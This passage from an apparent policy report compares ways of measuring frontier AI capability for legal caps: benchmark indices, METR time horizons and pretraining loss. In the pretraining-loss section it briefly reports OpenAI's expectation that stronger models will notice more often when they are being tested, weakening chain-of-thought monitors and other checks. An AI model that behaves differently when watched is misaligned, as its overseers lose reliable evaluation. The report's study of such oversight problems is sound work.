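Anthropic publishes its own index, the AECI, in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The index first appeared in the card for Claude Mythos Preview. It uses the same formula as Epoch AI's index but different data. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of the method, Anthropic's data cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic then combined these data with Epoch AI's public results.

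An AECI of 160 does not mean the same thing as an ECI of 160, because each fit sets its own starting point and unit. Even if Anthropic copied Epoch AI's anchors, the two scores would measure different abilities because they combine different mixtures of tests. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models have consistently scored higher in software engineering than their overall index would suggest. If Anthropic's internal tests lean towards programming, Claude models will do better on the AECI than on the ECI, but outsiders can't check whether the tests lean that way.

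The link between the two sets of tests is also weak. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so Anthropic's data are closer to the worked example, where only model M links the tests, than to Epoch AI's larger set of shared results. An odd result from one linking model could shift all the internal tests by several points relative to the public ones. Outsiders can't redo the calculation. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a blog post by a statistical consultant, had to read the values off a plot because Anthropic had not published them as numbers.

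Private tests are less likely to leak into training data because their questions never appear on the web. A regulator could get this advantage and a common scale by giving its own secret tests to every developer's models.

### Where the method breaks

At the record score of 174, Epoch AI's published slopes and difficulties imply an expected score of 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI. A result like the one on ARC-AGI gives almost no information about a model's ability. Suppose that scores on a test with ARC-AGI's slope typically vary by 10 percentage points at the middle of the curve. One point of ability moves the expected score there by about 5 percentage points, so the error in estimated ability is about 2 points. Near the top the noise shrinks, but the curve flattens faster. At an expected score of 99%, the noise is about 2 percentage points and one point of ability moves the score by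 only 0.2 percentage points, so the error is nearly 10 points. A cap requires precise measurement of the strongest models, which already score near the maximum on most of the tests.

Wrong answer keys make a test saturate sooner. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026), so a model that hasn't learned the wrong answers from the key can't score much above 93%. A curve that runs to 100% treats the missing 7% as missing ability, so it would underrate a perfect model.

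The hardest tests cause the opposite problem. When nearly every model scores close to zero, it is hard to tell from the results how difficult the test is, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If a test's difficulty is overestimated, the first model to do well on it gets too high a combined score. That score may fall as more results come in, which would be a problem for a regulator that had already banned the model.

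Contamination is harder to detect. The text that developers use for pretraining can include the questions and answers of published benchmarks, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. MMLU allows a crude check, because a model could score far above 93% only by reproducing the test's faulty answers. Most tests have no such check. Epoch AI warns that developers can also tune their models to particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. Epoch AI also runs tests itself, which helps when developers report only their best results, but not when a model has already seen the questions.

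Contamination can also make an honest developer's model look weaker than it is. In the worked example, M's inflated score made the easy test look easier relative to the hard one, so A's 73% on the easy test counted for less. Under a cap, a model could score below the limit because other companies' models had memorised a test.

The choice of tests matters as much as their quality. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

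Small editorial decisions can have a similar effect. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty, the halves together count twice as much in the fit as the original did, although the questions are the same. Ho and colleagues point this out and suggest fitting the formula to individual questions instead. They also note that their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

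Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a model's score can change after its release without any change to the model. In its table from around the start of 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September, GPT-5.2 had 153.3 and Gemini 3 Pro had 153.1. These changes are well within the margin of error, but they reversed the order of the two models. A legal limit of 153.5 would have banned Gemini 3 Pro under the first table and allowed it under the second.

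A legislature could stop this drift by freezing the list of tests and the fitted difficulties on the day the law passes. But the frozen tests would saturate within a few years, and the scale could no longer measure the models it was meant to limit. If the regulator added new tests instead, each one could shift where the cap falls. Accepting some drift is probably better than freezing the tests, provided that the law states who may add tests and how existing licences carry over. Even then, developers close to the cap would contest every change.

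Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That holds only if the logistic curve is the right one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the tests depend on the models. If researchers write new benchmarks to suit current models, some apparent changes in ability may come from changes in the tests.

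A score on the index has no known link to danger, and it is not a simple measure of useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. A cap at 174 would therefore have come too early for anyone worried about AI replacing office workers. Such a cap could also miss dangerous specialised systems, although Epoch AI keeps a separate cyber index that draws on many benchmarks outside the general one.

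### Rating tasks by what they demand

An inspector also can't tell from a single score which tasks a model will fail. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding, and another as fog gets thicker. A passenger who knows this can check the map or the weather before deciding whether to get in. For two of the others, winding roads and fog explain little of the variation in performance, so the passenger has to guess.

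Zhou and colleagues argue that researchers should build predictable systems and value predictability above raw performance. They call the field "Predictable AI" and define predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes, such as performance and safety, for present and future systems. Predictability is separate from ability. A program that sends every complaint to the wrong department has zero accuracy but is perfectly predictable. The self-driving example works because people can check for winding roads and fog before they set off. To predict how a general model will perform, people would need similar features to check for every kind of task.

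*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and others, 2025) introduces 18 rubrics. Each describes increasing levels of one demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, specialist knowledge of a subject, or awareness of what one does not know. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks. A question about drug dosage might rate high on medical knowledge, moderate on arithmetic and low on everything else.

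Fifteen language models answered the questions. For each model and each scale, the team estimated the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, which gives each model 18 ability scores instead of one. To predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, the method rates the question's demands and passes the ratings to a statistical predictor trained on the model's earlier results. For GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the predictor was right about 88% of the time. It also beat predictors that used the question's text instead of the ratings, especially on tasks and benchmarks unlike those in its training data.

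The ratings contribute only the improvement over always guessing that the model will succeed, which is smaller than the 88% suggests. For example, if a model gets 80% of questions right, that guess will be correct 80% of the time. The results on unfamiliar tasks matter more to a regulator, because dangerous uses will seldom look like benchmark questions.

The scales suit a cap mainly because they do not depend on which models exist. A question at level 4 for reasoning stays at level 4 when stronger models arrive, whereas its difficulty in an index can change each time the index is refitted. When models master the existing questions, testers can write harder ones and rate them with the same rubrics. A law could also set separate limits for different abilities, which would catch specialised systems that a limit on the average score would miss.

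But some ratings would change if a regulator replaced GPT-4o with another model as the rater, much as the results of Hernández-Orallo's sequence test change with the choice of reference machine. Developers could dispute a rubric's wording as easily as a benchmark's weight. A profile also describes only how a finished model answers questions that a grader can mark, so it gives little evidence about whether the model could carry a project through several weeks of work.

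## Measuring the length of task a system can finish

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. It reports the result as a time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the system has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The system usually needs much less time than the person, because it writes code quickly and has to look up fewer things.

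### How the method works

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method in March 2025.

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each came with instructions and an automatic check of the result. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as saying which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing share-trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

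2. They timed skilled people on the tasks. These people had about five years of relevant experience on average, and they made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the effect of one very slow person. For 21 tasks without a human time, researchers estimated the length.

3. They ran each AI model about eight times on every task, with tools for running code, and counted each attempt as a success or a failure.

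4. They fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, as in item response theory, but with the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it, while Epoch AI's index infers a test's difficulty from the models' scores.

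Suppose a model attempts many tasks of four different lengths, with these invented results:

| Task length | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 2.4 |
| 2 hours | 77% | 1.2 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0 |
| 32 hours | 23% | −1.2 |

Every fourfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by 1.2. The curve crosses 50% at 8 hours, which is the model's time horizon. The same curve gives a length for any other success rate. For example, 80% corresponds to log-odds of about 1.4, which the model reaches on tasks of about 97 minutes. Real results scatter widely around the curve.

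### From two seconds to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

The tasks then started to become too easy for the models. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Changing the tasks alone moved some models' scores by up to 57%. By February METR considered even the larger set nearly saturated. In May it warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

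On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new task set with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who took them. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, had already estimated the same growth rate and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

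The full title of the November update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's new tasks include some that need a person's judgement to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving on such tasks too, but a 27-hour horizon is weak evidence of how well they do them.

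### What a limit in hours would mean

A law could say that no system may complete, on its own, work that takes a skilled person a month. Legislators could debate that limit without any statistics, but they could hardly do so if the limit were an index score of 174. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that METR's chart, which uses this unit, helped build support for slowing AI down, including from Senator Sanders.

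Kwa and colleagues also used one month, or about 167 working hours, as their forecast target. New employees often start to be useful after about a month. In 2025 they expected AI to reach the target between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If task length doubled every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach 167 hours in under ten months, around September 2027.

Such a law would need careful wording, because the measured length of a task depends on which skilled person testers time. METR compares AI with someone who has little background on the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer. In a test on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor a month might take a maintainer two days.

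The law would also have to define a task. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. A system that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may also succeed every time on some of them and never on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A system below a one-month limit might therefore already complete some month-long tasks every time.

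### Error at the top of the scale

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At November's rate of progress, that interval spans about a year of improvement. Thomas Kwa (METR, 2026), replying to critics of the method, wrote that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

The estimate is less certain when a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, because the length at which it would fail half the time is then longer than any the testers tried. Suppose a stronger model scores 95%, 90%, 80% and 75% on the four lengths in the table. A straight line fitted to the log-odds gives a horizon of about 260 hours. If the model had scored 70% instead of 75% on the 32-hour tasks, the horizon would be about 150 hours. With 20 attempts at that length, the difference is one failure, which is enough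 to move the model from well above a one-month limit to below it.

Real results can be almost as sensitive. In an analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, originally 12 hours. Leaving out the few tasks that METR had made public cut it to just over 7 hours. Counting every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success improved the model's record but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without those failures.

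The human times are noisy too. Barry estimated that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but the data were also consistent with no reduction or with one of 60%.

METR's main reply is that the trend is more reliable than any one model's score. If a set of tasks is too easy, it raises every model's horizon, and the rate of growth stays about the same. An independent reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, supports this, finding that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's speeds would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's reply is therefore a good defence of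 using horizons for forecasts, but it does little to justify using them to enforce a cap, because a regulator has to decide whether a particular model is above the line.

### The cost of timing people

Most of the tasks in the 2025 set took people less than a working day. A regulator who wanted to enforce a one-month limit would need tasks that take people a month. Timing three people on each of 30 such tasks would take about 15,000 hours, six times the human effort in the whole 2025 study, even if everyone finished. Many would not, judging by that study, in which people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks longer than about a minute.

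METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages because, Kwa explains, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures would raise models' horizons by 28–47%. Leaving them out would matter more for month-long tasks, since more people would probably give up.

Experts' estimates are cheaper than timing people, and METR already relies on them. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the tasks in the January 2026 set had an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, and Kwa acknowledges that most of the longer tasks have no measured times. Barry judged that about 80% of these estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. At that margin, a task that an expert thinks will take a month could take anywhere from about a week to four months.

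*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes using AI models' results to predict how long tasks take humans. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models succeed, then converts difficulty into hours using tasks whose human times are known. This could help with new benchmarks with tasks of ordinary length. It would help less near a cap, because when every model fails a task, testers learn only that the task is hard.

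### Software with checkable answers

METR's standard tasks need a result that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning does too, so developers train their models heavily on similar work. Kwa accepts that this can make scores too optimistic, and says it is hard to avoid because the tasks would have to be more realistic than those AI companies build for training. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which are the kinds of task that companies buy as training data.

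Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found signs of the same bias. Progress had sped up on METR's horizons and on two other measures that lean towards programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI cautions, however, that its WeirdML data from before reasoning models cover only about a year.

Horizons also vary greatly by type of work. In a METR follow-up that Kwa cites, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Even within software, passing an automatic check can be a low standard. METR's *Notes* describe a review which found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

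Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published for work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because Naam converted index scores into horizons instead of using METR's measurements.

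METR agrees that its time horizons describe a limited range of work, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A cap on general capability would need horizons for many kinds of work, each measured with its own tasks and people timed doing them. A regulator with only a software horizon might stop a system that is useless outside programming, and would learn nothing about a system's skill at persuasion.

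### Fifty per cent or 99%

A system that fails half the time cannot replace a worker whose mistakes are serious. Kwa says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The 2025 models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, and the gap widens quickly at higher success rates. The model in the table has a 50% horizon of 8 hours, but its curve gives a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes.

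That figure depends on the curve assumed. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, which assumes that a system has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. On this curve, a system with an 8-hour half-life would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about seven minutes. The two curves give the same task length at 50% success, but the lengths they give at 99% differ almost threefold.

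Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, almost all of them free of errors. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Timing two people on each of 300 month-long tasks would take 50 person-years. METR points out that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same.

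Time horizons at low success rates may be more useful for a cap against dangerous systems, because an attacker who can retry without being caught does not need a reliable tool. According to its curve, the model in the table would succeed one time in ten on tasks of about 100 hours. A regulator who looked only at its 8-hour horizon could badly underestimate what a patient attacker might do with it.

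### What else makes long tasks hard

Critics also object that METR's longer tasks require more specialised knowledge. Recognising a shell script takes a few seconds and very little training, while the eight-hour trading task requires writing code for graphics chips. A model that learned more about graphics chips could therefore gain a longer horizon without getting better at carrying out long projects.

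METR answers this partly through its definition, which treats human time as a measure of a task's difficulty. It also hires people who already know the field, so their times mostly reflect doing the work rather than learning it. This helps with the human side of the comparison, but it does not show whether a model failed a long task because the task was long or because the model lacked the knowledge.

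Nguyen and Fithian tested how well a task's length predicts its difficulty for AI. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, letting difficulty rise at different rates across the range of lengths. Length predicted difficulty well overall, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold. Kwa mentions a similar puzzle in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. A job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

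A measure that mixes knowledge with persistence can still be useful, because a dangerous system would need both. But a one-month limit relies on difficulty continuing to rise with length well beyond the tasks for which anyone has good data. Testers could separate the effects of knowledge and length by giving models the same kind of project at several sizes, so that the work gets longer but requires the same knowledge.

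## Pretraining loss as a common measure across developers

Measuring pretraining loss requires only some text that the model has not seen, while an index of benchmarks requires results from many tests and a time horizon requires skilled people to do the tasks first. Developers calculate the loss repeatedly during pretraining, so a regulator with access to it would have some warning before a model is finished. Companies long kept these figures secret because rivals could use them to judge how good a developer's methods are. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its figures and proposed using them as a basis for shared limits. Anthropic published its own twelve days later and argued against relying on them.

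### What the number means

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every point it gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss (in full, cross-entropy loss) depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ)

perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens in the test text, p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Loss is therefore the logarithm of perplexity, and OpenAI publishes it as log-perplexity.

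Take the text "the cat sat", treat each word as one token, and let two models predict it with these invented probabilities:

| Word | Model A's probability | −ln p | Model B's probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| cat | 1/4 | 1.39 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| sat | 1/8 | 2.08 | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| Loss (average) | | 1.39 | | 0.92 |
| Perplexity | | 4 | | 2.5 |

A perplexity of 4 means that model A was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Model B predicted the words better, so its perplexity is 2.5.

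Loss also measures compression. An efficient code stores likely words in fewer bits than unlikely ones, ideally using log₂(1/p) bits for a word with probability p. The three words take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits to store using model A's probabilities and 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 bits using model B's. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, starts from this equivalence and describes AI development as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of text.

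### Why better prediction tends to bring broader ability

Text records the results of many kinds of thinking, and a model cannot predict some of it well without doing something similar. A model that has not memorised the answer to "37 × 24 =" must multiply to reliably give 888 a high probability. Predicting the last line of a legal argument can likewise require reasoning from its premises, and predicting a program's output can require working through its code. Training on prediction therefore improves many skills at once, without anyone having to list them.

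Pretraining loss is an average over tokens, so it does not show which skill improved. Suppose one token in a thousand requires a difficult piece of reasoning, and a new model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 where the old one gave 0.1. The loss falls by ln 9 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0022. It would fall by the same amount if the new model only got better at guessing where programmers put spaces, raising its probability for the right token from 0.90 to 0.92 on a tenth of all tokens. That is about a tenth of how much the loss of OpenAI's models fell in a typical year before 2026. A small change in loss may therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all.

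### OpenAI's curve and its proposed limits

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The loss curve starts at about 0.99 with GPT-3.5. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of OpenAI's and Anthropic's data, gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026.

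机器之心 also lists Pachocki's reasons for choosing this measure. One number summarises a wide range of abilities, and it does not saturate as readily as a benchmark. It could give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

A limit on loss, unlike one on computing power, would also apply however little computing power a developer used to reach the limit. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. California's and New York's AI safety laws use 10²⁶ FLOP as their threshold, so a company can set capability records without reaching that threshold.

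Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. That is a perplexity of about 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of a coin toss, compared with about 2.7 at the start of the curve. The 0.68 to 0.70 range is an extrapolation from recent progress, and Pachocki does not know what the new abilities will be. Pachocki also expects models at that level to notice more often when someone is testing them, and expects today's main methods of checking their behaviour to work less well.

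Under the proposal, developers would commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki did not specify a loss for the first limit.

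On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, proposed a broader version. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026), they want companies to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity as the measure but gave no number, so two companies could endorse this version and still disagree about whether the next model is legal.

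Nobody has a table that converts loss into abilities. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a reply included in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A regulator could still use loss to rank models, but could not calculate how much danger a further 0.02 drop in loss would add.

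### The faster fall since February 2026

Two days after OpenAI's publication, METR released *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of between four and ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll.

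Starting from November's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, or about a year and a half at the old one.

The commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI's recent history largely explains the break. By this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra or a model with the same pretraining followed five or six months later, enough time for one more large training run. If this is right, the steep line partly reflects OpenAI catching up, and extrapolating it will overestimate how fast the loss falls from now on.

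The test itself may also have distorted the curve. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of unseen text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, partly because developers have recently trained their models more heavily on code, which makes up the test. Vladimir Ivanov of the research group Aether checked this on models with public weights in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026). Losses on code, web pages and a mixture of other text correlated strongly, and the choice among them barely affected the results. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, but Ivanov used scraped text, whereas OpenAI used its own code. A model trained on more code in OpenAI's house style would predict the company's test better without being more capable in general.

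Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own combined score, the METR Capability Index, shows a break at that time, although ability might be expected to rise faster if the loss really is falling seven times as fast. Techkoll reports that on 5 December three METR researchers suggested an explanation. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, the text they produce while working through a problem, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. By this account, OpenAI's scores could have risen mainly through better use of output before 2026 and mainly through better prediction since then. METR published the idea in a note, and it reviews notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

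### Anthropic's curve, and why it looks three times better

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, called loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's curve in return.

机器之心 reports a pretraining loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus a year later. It gives 0.279 for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet from June 2024 to February 2025, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released Claude model. It also lists three unreleased models, which reached 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

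METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic's rate of improvement also depends on which models are included. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to November's unreleased model. The unreleased model's loss is 0.025 below Mythos Preview's, while Fable 5.2's is only 0.013 below it, so a regulator who saw only released models would have missed about half of the improvement since Mythos Preview.

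Fable 5.2's loss is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but that doesn't make it a far better predictor. The two companies use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and loss is an average per token. If a tokenizer cuts the same text into more pieces, each piece is easier to predict on average, and the loss per token is lower. To remove this effect, divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes (in English text, a letter takes up one byte):

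loss per byte = loss per token × (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes)

Suppose two developers test their models on the same 1,200-byte passage, and both models assign the same probability to the whole passage.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 300 | 400 |
| Total loss | 240 | 240 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The models predict the passage equally well, but a loss limit of 0.70 per token would ban B's model and allow A's. For A, that limit equals 0.175 per byte, which for B would be 0.525 per token.

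On the day OpenAI made its proposal, David Manheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word, so an unadjusted comparison would place Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right that it is not hard, and Ivanov made such an adjustment to compare models from many developers. Manheim did not dispute this, but thought that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

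OpenAI's curve may need the same correction. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures do not account for the change. If the new tokenizer split the test text into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.859 in the old units. The difference of 0.045 is about two years' progress at the rate METR found before 2026. Correcting for it would make the curve after GPT-4 look less flat, but would not remove a break that came two years later.

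Tokenizers alone cannot easily explain why Anthropic's figures are so much lower than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's tokenizer would have to split text into more than three times as many pieces. The companies also tested on different texts, and METR warns against comparing the two series directly. Some text is easier to predict. Routine code, for example, contains long stretches that any good model can complete, while a conversation transcript does not.

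Converting losses between test texts is harder than converting them between tokenizers, but it may be possible. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) found that the losses of models on two different datasets follow a shifted power law, meaning that after subtracting a constant from each loss, one is proportional to a power of the other. This held even when some training data was entirely code and other data contained none. To find the constants, a regulator would need several models with known losses on both texts, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published such losses.

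A regulator could avoid the conversion by testing every developer's models on one secret text and reporting the loss per byte. The text would have to be newer than the models' training data, as Ivanov's was, and the regulator would have to replace it regularly. Each replacement would raise the same linking problem that new benchmarks cause for an index. The regulator would also have to choose the mix of code, prose and other material, and developers whose models are strongest in one kind of text could object. Until such a test exists, loss is most useful for comparing successive models from one company, which Don't Worry About the Vase calls the most important comparison.

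### Progress that loss cannot detect

Even a perfectly comparable loss would miss whatever a developer adds after pretraining. 机器之心 sets out the comparison that Kaplan drew between loss and the AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
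| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measured their losses on different scales, so the table allows comparisons only within each company. OpenAI's first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o because OpenAI used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train it to reason. GPT-4.5, a larger model without this training, has both a lower loss and a lower score than o3. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

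The scores come from Anthropic, which tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the public one. But Epoch AI's public index gives the same order. In its table from around the start of 2026, GPT-4.5 scored 137 (interval 131 to 139) and o3 scored 147 (interval 144 to 149). Loss and capability diverge further over a longer period. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, while its models gained about 26 points on the same index.

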